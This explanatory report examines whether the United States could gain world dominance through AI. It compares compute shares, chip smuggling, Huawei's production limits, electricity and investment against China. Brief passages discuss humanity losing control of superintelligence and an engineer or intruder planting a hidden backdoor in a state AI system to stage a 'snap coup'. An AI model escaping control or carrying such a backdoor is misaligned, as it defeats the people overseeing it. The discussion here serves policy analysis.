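# Could the United States dominate the world through AI, and who would govern its lead?

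## What is claimed when people say America could dominate through AI?

The United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, and its private investors put more money into the field than those of any other country. China comes second by most measures. Some American writers and officials conclude from this that their country could use AI to gain lasting superiority over every other country.

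The word "dominance" causes much of the confusion because people use it to mean a large share of a market, the best models of the year, an economy that no rival can catch, or the ability to give orders to other governments. If the United States has one of these, that is weak evidence that it will get the others.

### Making and running a frontier model

The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can carry out tasks on a computer. Each model is a set of numbers called parameters, with trillions of them in the biggest systems. Developers start from random values and feed the model text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the model can write an essay or a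 working program. Developers then train it further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions and reasons through longer tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that do this arithmetic. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure their total compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A few companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, own the largest fleets of data centres and are known as hyperscalers.

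*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, explains that compute matters because AI performance rises predictably as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute they use. These "scaling laws" are observed patterns that could one day stop holding, but while they hold, a developer can improve a model by spending more, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Developers have so far kept spending. The compute used to train a model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. The chips also need power, and the Council cites a forecast that data centres will use 7 to 12 per cent of American electricity by 2028, up from 4 per cent in 2023.

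Researchers are the remaining input, because better training methods produce stronger models from the same chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for an American race to advanced AI in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. If he is right, a country's chip count measures only part of its position in AI.

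Compute still matters after training ends, because every use of a model takes chips and electricity. A country with more of both can run more copies of a model at once and use them for more work, including designing the next model.

Capability also spreads, both to other countries and into everyday use within each country. Economists call this diffusion. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models. Others use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it cheaply acquires part of the stronger model's ability. The US government tries to slow its rivals with export controls, which restrict foreign sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

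### AGI, the intelligence explosion and the lead

Most claims of American dominance concern AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Looser definitions are common. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human ability. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that the line between the two is thin, because a system that could do every human task at computer speed would already be superhuman. The definition matters for geopolitics because a machine that handles many office jobs would make a country richer, but the larger claims about military power assume a machine that can replace the country's best scientists.

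An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) argues that human researchers now set the pace, because they choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, but that once AI systems do most of this work, each improved model will speed up the work on its successor. According to the paper, shortages of chips or energy might slow the process, but AI could help with these too, for instance by designing faster chips.

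The lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The same lead in months can mean very different gaps in capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured the length of software tasks that models complete successfully half the time, with length defined as the time a human engineer would need. The Council cites METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months over six years. At that pace, a seven-month lead means that the leader's models can manage tasks twice as long as the follower's. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same seven-month lead would contain seven doublings, and the leader's models would manage tasks 2⁷ = 128 times as long.

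### From being ahead to a decisive advantage

Being ahead means having the best models now. Staying ahead means keeping that position while rivals copy, spend and hire.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses the term in its title for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a more demanding term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has this when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to the definition Mateusz quotes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. Bostrom's wording concerns ability, so a state could hold such an advantage and never use it. It also requires that the domination be complete, so a country with the largest economy on earth would fall short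 if a poorer rival kept a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

The space race shows that a country can be ahead in a technology without staying ahead or dominating its rivals. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first human in 1961, but by 1969 Americans were walking on the Moon. The Soviet lead had given Moscow neither an unbeatable economy nor control over the United States. The American victory did not bring control either, as the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two more decades.

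### Three doctrines

Experts disagree about whether AI could ever confer an advantage of the kind Bostrom defined. Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three doctrines.

Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power. In their account, AI takes over AI research, which keeps widening the leader's advantage, and the leader applies the same research capacity to weapons until it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. It can then shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. The doctrine depends on the assumption that the operators will keep control of their system. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect roughly the same pace of progress, but they believe humanity will lose control of superintelligence and most likely die out or lose its power for good. Adherents of the replacement doctrine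 expect AI to take over much of human work, with large gains and serious harms, but they do not expect any state to acquire weapons that let it prevail over all others.

Aschenbrenner belongs with the dominance doctrine, and Amadori and colleagues cite him throughout their account of it. The Council of Economic Advisers reasons along the lines of replacement. It asks whether AI will cause a second divergence like that of the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. In the studies it collects, which assume that AI only partly replaces human labour, the estimated gain in the level of GDP ranges from about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. For AI that could do everything, the Council cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate of 45 per cent growth a year, but it leaves AGI out of its analysis.

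The Trump administration's main policy document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), is harder to classify, because its stated goal is dominance *in* AI and it at most hints at dominance *through* AI. It opens with a statement in which President Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The word "technological" limits the aim to gaining and keeping a lead in technology. Senior officials go further in the plan's introduction, as quoted by The Hill, writing that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". The government's web page for the plan has "security" in place of "military". Setting standards and gaining these benefits would still fall far short of ruling other states, and the officials want the country's allies to win the race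 too. Trump does add that such breakthroughs could reshape the global balance of power, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's language than to the Council's.

### The argument in four premises

The dominance doctrine concerns whoever comes first. It gives no reason to expect that this will be the United States, and an adherent who thought China would win could use every step of it. To reach the conclusion that America could dominate the world, one needs four premises:

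1. The inputs premise: the United States has most of what it takes to build and run frontier AI.
2. The lead premise: these inputs yield a lead at the time when it matters.
3. The power premise: the lead gives power over rivals, including well-armed ones.
4. The control premise: some American actor, whether a company, an agency or a president, can hold this power and direct it for long.

The conclusion requires all four premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones above it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Few people who argue for American dominance defend all four.

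The premise about inputs is the best documented. The Council of Economic Advisers finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI, followed by China and then the European Union. It puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 74 per cent as of May 2025, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States against $9 billion in China. It cautions in the same paper that the compute share comes from a dataset covering only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and that the investment figure leaves out government spending. China's public spending on AI was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations warns against assuming a lasting American advantage in researchers, since different measures of talent support different answers. China may have an outright advantage in electricity. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade it built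 roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Support for the lead premise is thinner, and some of the evidence against it comes from the Council of Economic Advisers. The Council calls the performance gap between each country's best models "relatively small", and quotes a Microsoft report that put Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, just 11 months behind the American frontier. An advocate can answer that today's gap matters much less than the gap on the day AI takes over AI research. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine holds that whoever crosses that threshold with even a slight lead could make it insurmountable. Aschenbrenner shares this view, but he thinks the American lead depends on laboratories improving their security. He expects Western laboratories to have better algorithms, perhaps as great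 an advantage as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger, but thinks their security was so poor in 2024 that China could simply steal the algorithms.

Some sceptics question what the race is about. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. But Chinese policymakers and most of the Chinese industry care more about efficient models and getting AI into wide use. A country could do well at both even if it came second in the race to AGI.

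Aschenbrenner states the power premise more boldly than anyone else here. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, while robot factories produced enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

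Mateusz uses Iraq as evidence for the other side, listing it with Vietnam and Afghanistan as a war in which the United States was far stronger than its opponent but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. His verdict on Iraq is a little harsh, since the 2003 invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks, but years of effort failed to shape what came after it as the United States wanted. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can destroy an army in the field, but Bostrom's definition requires much more. Mateusz's standard is stricter than Bostrom's because he wants the leader to impose its will without unacceptable moral harm, which a ruthless state would not care about.

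CNAS argues on more practical grounds that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks and do so more cheaply than by other means. It says a state might gain power through faster economic growth, influence over the world's information and new military capabilities. It also says loss of control and political upheaval could shift the balance of power, and a leading state could suffer from either.

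Aschenbrenner's essay warns that dictators could use millions of AI-controlled robots to police a population and watch every citizen, and that the robots would never disobey. Such robots could in principle also hold a foreign country where human occupiers have failed, as in Iraq.

They would also change politics at home, which bears directly on the control premise. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence. He proposes that, once an American victory is certain, Washington offer China and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of dangerous AI. This is more specific than most such proposals. Mateusz complains that advocates of a race usually don't explain what the United States would do after winning it. Even Aschenbrenner's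 plan assumes that the government stays in control of its own AI system and keeps to one policy for years.

Amadori and colleagues doubt that a winning state would remain stable, and they worry most about democracies. An engineer or an outside intruder could plant a hidden backdoor in the system, and whoever commanded the system could carry out a "snap coup" against the existing authorities. The people already in charge could also decide to stay in power without using a backdoor, because the system would make them far less dependent on voters, legislators or soldiers. A stronger case for the power premise therefore makes the control premise harder to assume.

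## How large is the American advantage in computing power, and can it last?

The premise that the United States leads in the inputs to AI is strongest on chips. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of national comparisons by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

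Epoch works this out mainly from trade data. Almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so most countries import theirs, and customs records show where the chips went. Epoch then adds the chips that countries make for themselves, which is why the Chinese figure includes Huawei's output. Earlier estimates relied on lists of known AI data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used one such list to put the American share at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. These lists miss data centres that countries don't disclose, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese data cover only verified systems and give a lower bound. Customs records don't depend on disclosure of data centres, although smugglers can falsify them.

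The American share has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, gives the United States 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which means it increases about 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, roughly three-quarters of the compute supplied between 2022 and mid-2026 arrived in the last eighteen months, so the most recent shares count most towards the total.

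China received 18 per cent of the chips, according to Banyan Hill, but these supplied less than 10 per cent of the computing power because they are weaker on average.

### Why some estimates give China only 5 per cent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China a much smaller share. By its count, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. For this estimate, Epoch started from the chipmakers' sales and asked who bought the chips. It left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

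The customs estimate counts hardware by location, regardless of who owns it. It can include some smuggled hardware, because Chinese customs may record the arrival of a server that the exporting country never recorded as leaving for China. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though trade statistics alone cannot prove it.

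Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them from both ends of the trade. At the export end, the researchers added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the itemised total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that the known cases cover about a quarter of the trade.

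For the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The export method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the vendor method gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate is a guess, and Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

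Counting smuggled chips closes most of the gap between Epoch's two figures for China. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and the Chinese companies' 5 per cent share comes to a little over 1 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises China's share to 8 or 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the customs estimate. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, so the match may be partly luck. Even if smugglers brought in 1.6 million, more than China obtained legally, China would have had about 2.8 million, or 14 per cent of the world's supply.

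Rented compute also matters, because a Chinese developer can train a model on someone else's chips in Malaysia. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026. A colleague instead estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models need for training and everyday use, and got almost the same number. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right within an order of magnitude.

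ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power. Their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models is larger, about a third, because they sit in bigger clusters than Chinese-made chips. That third equals about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Since November 2026 a US rule has required licences for such rentals, so this supply could shrink if Washington enforces the rule.

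A more recent study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a higher estimate of China's computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on the study, puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of the capacity on American-designed chips. If that is right, most of China's computing power depends on what American companies sell and what the US government allows or fails to prevent.

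### Lithography, yields and memory

The obvious solution for China is to make its own chips. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies on a company called SMIC to manufacture them. SMIC's difficulties begin with lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength produces very fine patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has ever made these machines, and it does not ship them to China.

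SMIC therefore uses older machines and exposes the same layer of silicon several times, which is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that fits 224 million. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

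Next comes yield, the share of chips that work. An AI chip contains one or more large pieces of silicon called dies, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially as its area grows:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here Y is the yield, D the number of defects per unit of area and A the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of these chips work, the yield for an 800-square-millimetre AI die on the same production line would be 0.7^(800/137), or about 12 per cent. Huawei responded by shrinking the logic dies in its newest chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres so that more would work, though each die holds fewer transistors. Phone chips also compete for the same factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that SMIC gave Ascend dies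 only a small part of its capacity because smaller phone processors made better business sense.

Memory is the tightest limit on China's AI chip production for now. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching data, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. In the same estimate, half of the 1.5 million chips will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will rely on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

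Those 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has six to seven times the computing power. Google's own AI chips widen the American advantage. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in the whole year.

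More memory alone would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it expects the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. The 2026 gap is much larger than the one for total output because this comparison leaves out Huawei's foreign and slower memory. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply to it in 2028, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

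H100-equivalents somewhat overstate Nvidia's lead because they measure arithmetic and ignore the speed of memory. By memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from domestic HBM in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent. Software, however, adds to Nvidia's lead. Epoch reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. The earlier launch helps, but each of those chips will still need memory.

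Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, dating the opening of each building by signs such as moving fans on the cooling towers. Construction crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and by August 2026 the site held about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch projects that Horinger will hold 141,000 by early 2028. The sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026, more than eight times Horinger's capacity in August.

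### What if China pooled its compute?

National totals may be the wrong comparison, because each frontier model is trained by a single project and no American company has access to 72 per cent of the world's compute. If Beijing gave one developer access to most of China's chips, that developer might match the best-equipped American one even though China as a whole was far behind.

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Epoch assumes that 12 to 16 million of them were already running. On that assumption, OpenAI had between 10 and 15 per cent of the compute in operation.

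If China holds 10 per cent of the world's compute and pools two-thirds of it, the project gets 6.7 per cent, clearly less than OpenAI. If China's share is 15 per cent, the project gets 10 per cent, about the same as OpenAI. The table shows the same calculation in millions of H100-equivalents under different ways of counting China's supply. For 2026 it assumes that OpenAI kept quadrupling its compute each year, as it had in 2024 and 2025.

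| What counts as China's compute | China's total | Two-thirds pooled | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, end of 2025 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| The same plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| All chips in China plus rentals abroad, April 2026 (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 | 1.9 | about 2.7 |
| The same, later in 2026 (Institute for Progress) | 4.6 | 3.1 | about 5 |

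OpenAI stays ahead in every row, but by less than the national ratio of seven to one. It also has to serve hundreds of millions of users with the same chips. If serving them took half its compute, it would have had 0.85 million H100-equivalents left for research at the end of 2025, fewer than a Chinese project that did only research.

China would find it hard to pool its computing power. Smuggled chips often arrive in small lots through many vendors, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together. A state project would also have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software, and its rented chips would sit in foreign data centres, some owned by American companies. Washington could respond with its own pooled project. If it pooled two-thirds of the American share, it would have 48 per cent of the world's compute, which would restore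 the seven-to-one ratio.

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known version of the concentration argument. It responds to readers who objected that the group's earlier scenario, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and 2028 while China trails by three to six months, underrated China. The paper starts from an estimate that in 2024 the United States had 75 per cent of the advanced chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. It expects these shares to hold through 2027, partly because Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones and, by its estimate, paid 60 per cent more for their compute than they would have without export controls.

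In the scenario, China has 15 per cent of the world's computing power. It begins to pool its chips in 2026, and one national project soon holds 10 per cent of the world total. American computing power stays divided among companies, but the largest company's share grows to 15 to 20 per cent, so the United States keeps a modest lead. The AI Futures Project calls its assumptions conservative because they favour China. It assumes that Washington keeps enforcing its export controls badly, that China centralises almost completely by 2027, and that the United States hardly centralises at all. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the American lead grows.

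Later figures mostly strengthen the argument. Epoch now estimates China's share at 10 per cent, which would leave a national project with less than 7 per cent. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2026 while the world total tripled, it would end the year with about 14 to 19 per cent, much as the AI Futures Project expected. Chinese companies were also still seeking chips separately. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in South-East Asia, and US officials returned the applications without a decision. But in a crisis, Beijing could decide to pool Chinese companies' compute sooner than it could build chip factories.

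### Dependence on Taiwan

The American advantage in chips depends on factories in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in its first year, about 9.6 per cent of global GDP, and would severely restrict the supply of processors (Insurance Journal, 2026). In an exercise reported in RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, American officials and industry representatives played through an attempt by China to take control of Taiwan and found no good short-term response to the loss of its chips.

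Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. The researchers used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace chips into the products that contain them. A car factory that buys no advanced chips itself still stops if its suppliers can't get any. RAND argues that the countries best able to withstand such a disruption have an advantage in strategic competition, and by Epoch's estimate the United States would withstand one better than China.

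A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would damage the growth of American AI more than that of Chinese AI, even though it would hurt China's economy more than America's. The United States took 78 per cent of the new supply of AI compute in early 2026, nearly all of it on chips from Taiwan, so it has the most new compute to lose. China receives much less, and some of that comes from SMIC's factories on the mainland.

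The war would not quickly eliminate the American lead, because the chips already installed would keep working. If the world's stock of chips triples again in 2026, as Epoch expects, it will reach about 60 million H100-equivalents, with more than 40 million in the United States. Huawei could add about 1 million a year with Chinese memory. At that rate, China would need a very long time to catch up, unless the war also destroyed American data centres or Chinese factories improved much faster than Epoch thinks they can.

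Even in peacetime, the United States cannot quickly get more chips. CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, since new factories take years to build. A chip sold to China may therefore be one that an American developer goes without.

### Electricity

China's advantage in power generation is as lopsided as America's in chips. In the market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Shayne Heffernan reports that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028. That shortfall would be almost as large as the expected capacity of all American data centres at the end of 2026, which ChinaTalk puts at 56 gigawatts.

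A shortage of 49 gigawatts could leave a large part of America's new chips without electricity. At OpenAI's ratio of 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, that much power would run about 44 million H100-equivalents, five times what the Institute for Progress expects China to have in 2027. The true number would be higher, because newer chips do more with the same power.

China can use its spare electricity to make up for weaker chips, up to a point. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips in order to rival Nvidia's best machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. On a larger scale, Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, compared with about 1.1 at OpenAI's data centres. China therefore looks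 stronger when analysts measure compute in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's database of chip owners, puts China's share of gigawatts at about 11 per cent, twice its share of computing power in the same database.

But electricity adds computing power only if there are chips to use it. Heffernan believes that electricity will decide the contest, yet he estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, arguing that a country needs the energy only once it has the chips, and that the United States will find enough electricity to avoid a bottleneck through 2028.

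American companies are trying to secure more electricity. Semafor's *China's green energy exports to US grow* reports that the oil company Chevron has agreed to sell Microsoft electricity for a data centre in Texas. Other technology companies are turning to natural gas too. The United States is also buying more batteries and green-energy equipment from China, which gives Beijing some influence over the American build-out. Heffernan thinks Washington could speed it up through permits, grid connections and finance for nuclear plants. Local opposition and slow approvals could still hold projects back, but Americans know how to build power plants, whereas China can't yet build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

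For the next two years, the chip shortage will probably hurt China more than the power shortage hurts the United States. The balance could shift later, because every new generation of data centres adds to America's demand for power while China gradually gets better at making chips.

### Why the 2030s would suit China better

The AI Futures Project built its case around an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and concedes that China will be in a strong position if the explosion comes in the 2030s. If export controls are weakly enforced, the group expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 and China to make significant quantities of its own chips in the early 2030s. If enforcement were strict and covered chipmaking equipment, China might not become independent until the late 2030s. In a LessWrong discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter who appears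 to have helped write the group's scenario goes further, giving China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute and AI capability after 2030. The commenter argues that China might master extreme ultraviolet lithography by then, and that the United States will run into power shortages that China won't face.

Epoch's more detailed work on Huawei makes a reversal as early as 2030 look unlikely. In an optimistic case for China, where its memory makers devote eighteen times as much silicon to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be fourteen to twenty times its 2026 output, but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Europe 2031 also forecasts only a modest rise in China's share of the world's AI capacity, to about 15 per cent by 2031.

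After that date the outlook is much less clear. Huawei's main long-term plan is LogicFolding, a method of stacking layers of circuits so that a chip can hold more transistors without finer printing. Huawei hopes that by 2031 two layers from SMIC's older machines will match the density of a far more advanced process. Most of the tools for bonding the layers fall outside American export controls, and Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging chips. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. A large AI chip is much harder to stack, because both layers must be free of defects and the heat has to escape. The first Ascend chip with this design is due in 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

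American growth may also slow before then. Epoch puts the industry's spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of the world's output. The hyperscalers have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year, and they can't do that for long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. The leading laboratories face a limit as well. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their use every year while the total tripled, they would be using about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. A slowdown would give China a better chance of narrowing the gap.

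American chip exports could narrow the advantage sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

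## Do money and researchers also favour the United States?

The United States spends far more on AI than China does. It also used to employ more of the world's top researchers, but a count published in September 2026 found more of them working in China.

### Investment and capital spending

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's annual statistical report, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The ratio was 23 to 1, up from about 12 to 1 in 2024. The figures cover venture capital and other private funding deals. A few very large deals, such as OpenAI's $40 billion round, account for most of the money.

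This comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because it leaves out government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to invest for a return while serving its industrial priorities. Stanford cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. Adding the whole $184 billion to China's private total since 2013 would cut the American total over that period from 5.7 times China's to 2.4 times. This correction is rough, because the periods don't match and it leaves out American public money. For 2025 alone, adding the estimated $56 billion of Chinese public spending on AI cuts the American total to about 4 times China's.

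Some of the Chinese state's money goes to companies that fail. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. ChinaTalk sees this less as a sign of collapse than as Beijing's usual industrial policy, which it also followed for solar panels and electric cars.

Private investment also excludes what large companies spend on their own data centres and chips, which is the larger sum. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts American data-centre investment in 2026 at around $800 billion and China's AI capital spending at $139 billion, a ratio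 of just under six to one. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects a similar ratio, with over $785 billion from the six largest American companies and $140 to $165 billion from China's leading technology companies, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026).

China's total AI spending is hard to measure because its three big state-owned telecoms operators are moving money from phone networks into computing. China Mobile, for example, planned $19.7 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*, but only part of it pays for AI. Counting the operators' whole budgets would therefore overstate China's AI spending, while leaving them out would miss an important part of the state's contribution. Rhodium includes the operators in its survey and tries to separate their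 AI spending from the rest. The uncertainty is too small to change the overall comparison, since even China Mobile's entire budget is less than 3 per cent of what the Americans are spending.

The Chinese government's data-centre plan would not close the gap either. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network running mostly on Chinese chips. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, points out that officials had already announced the figure in January 2025, and that it comes to only about $60 billion a year.

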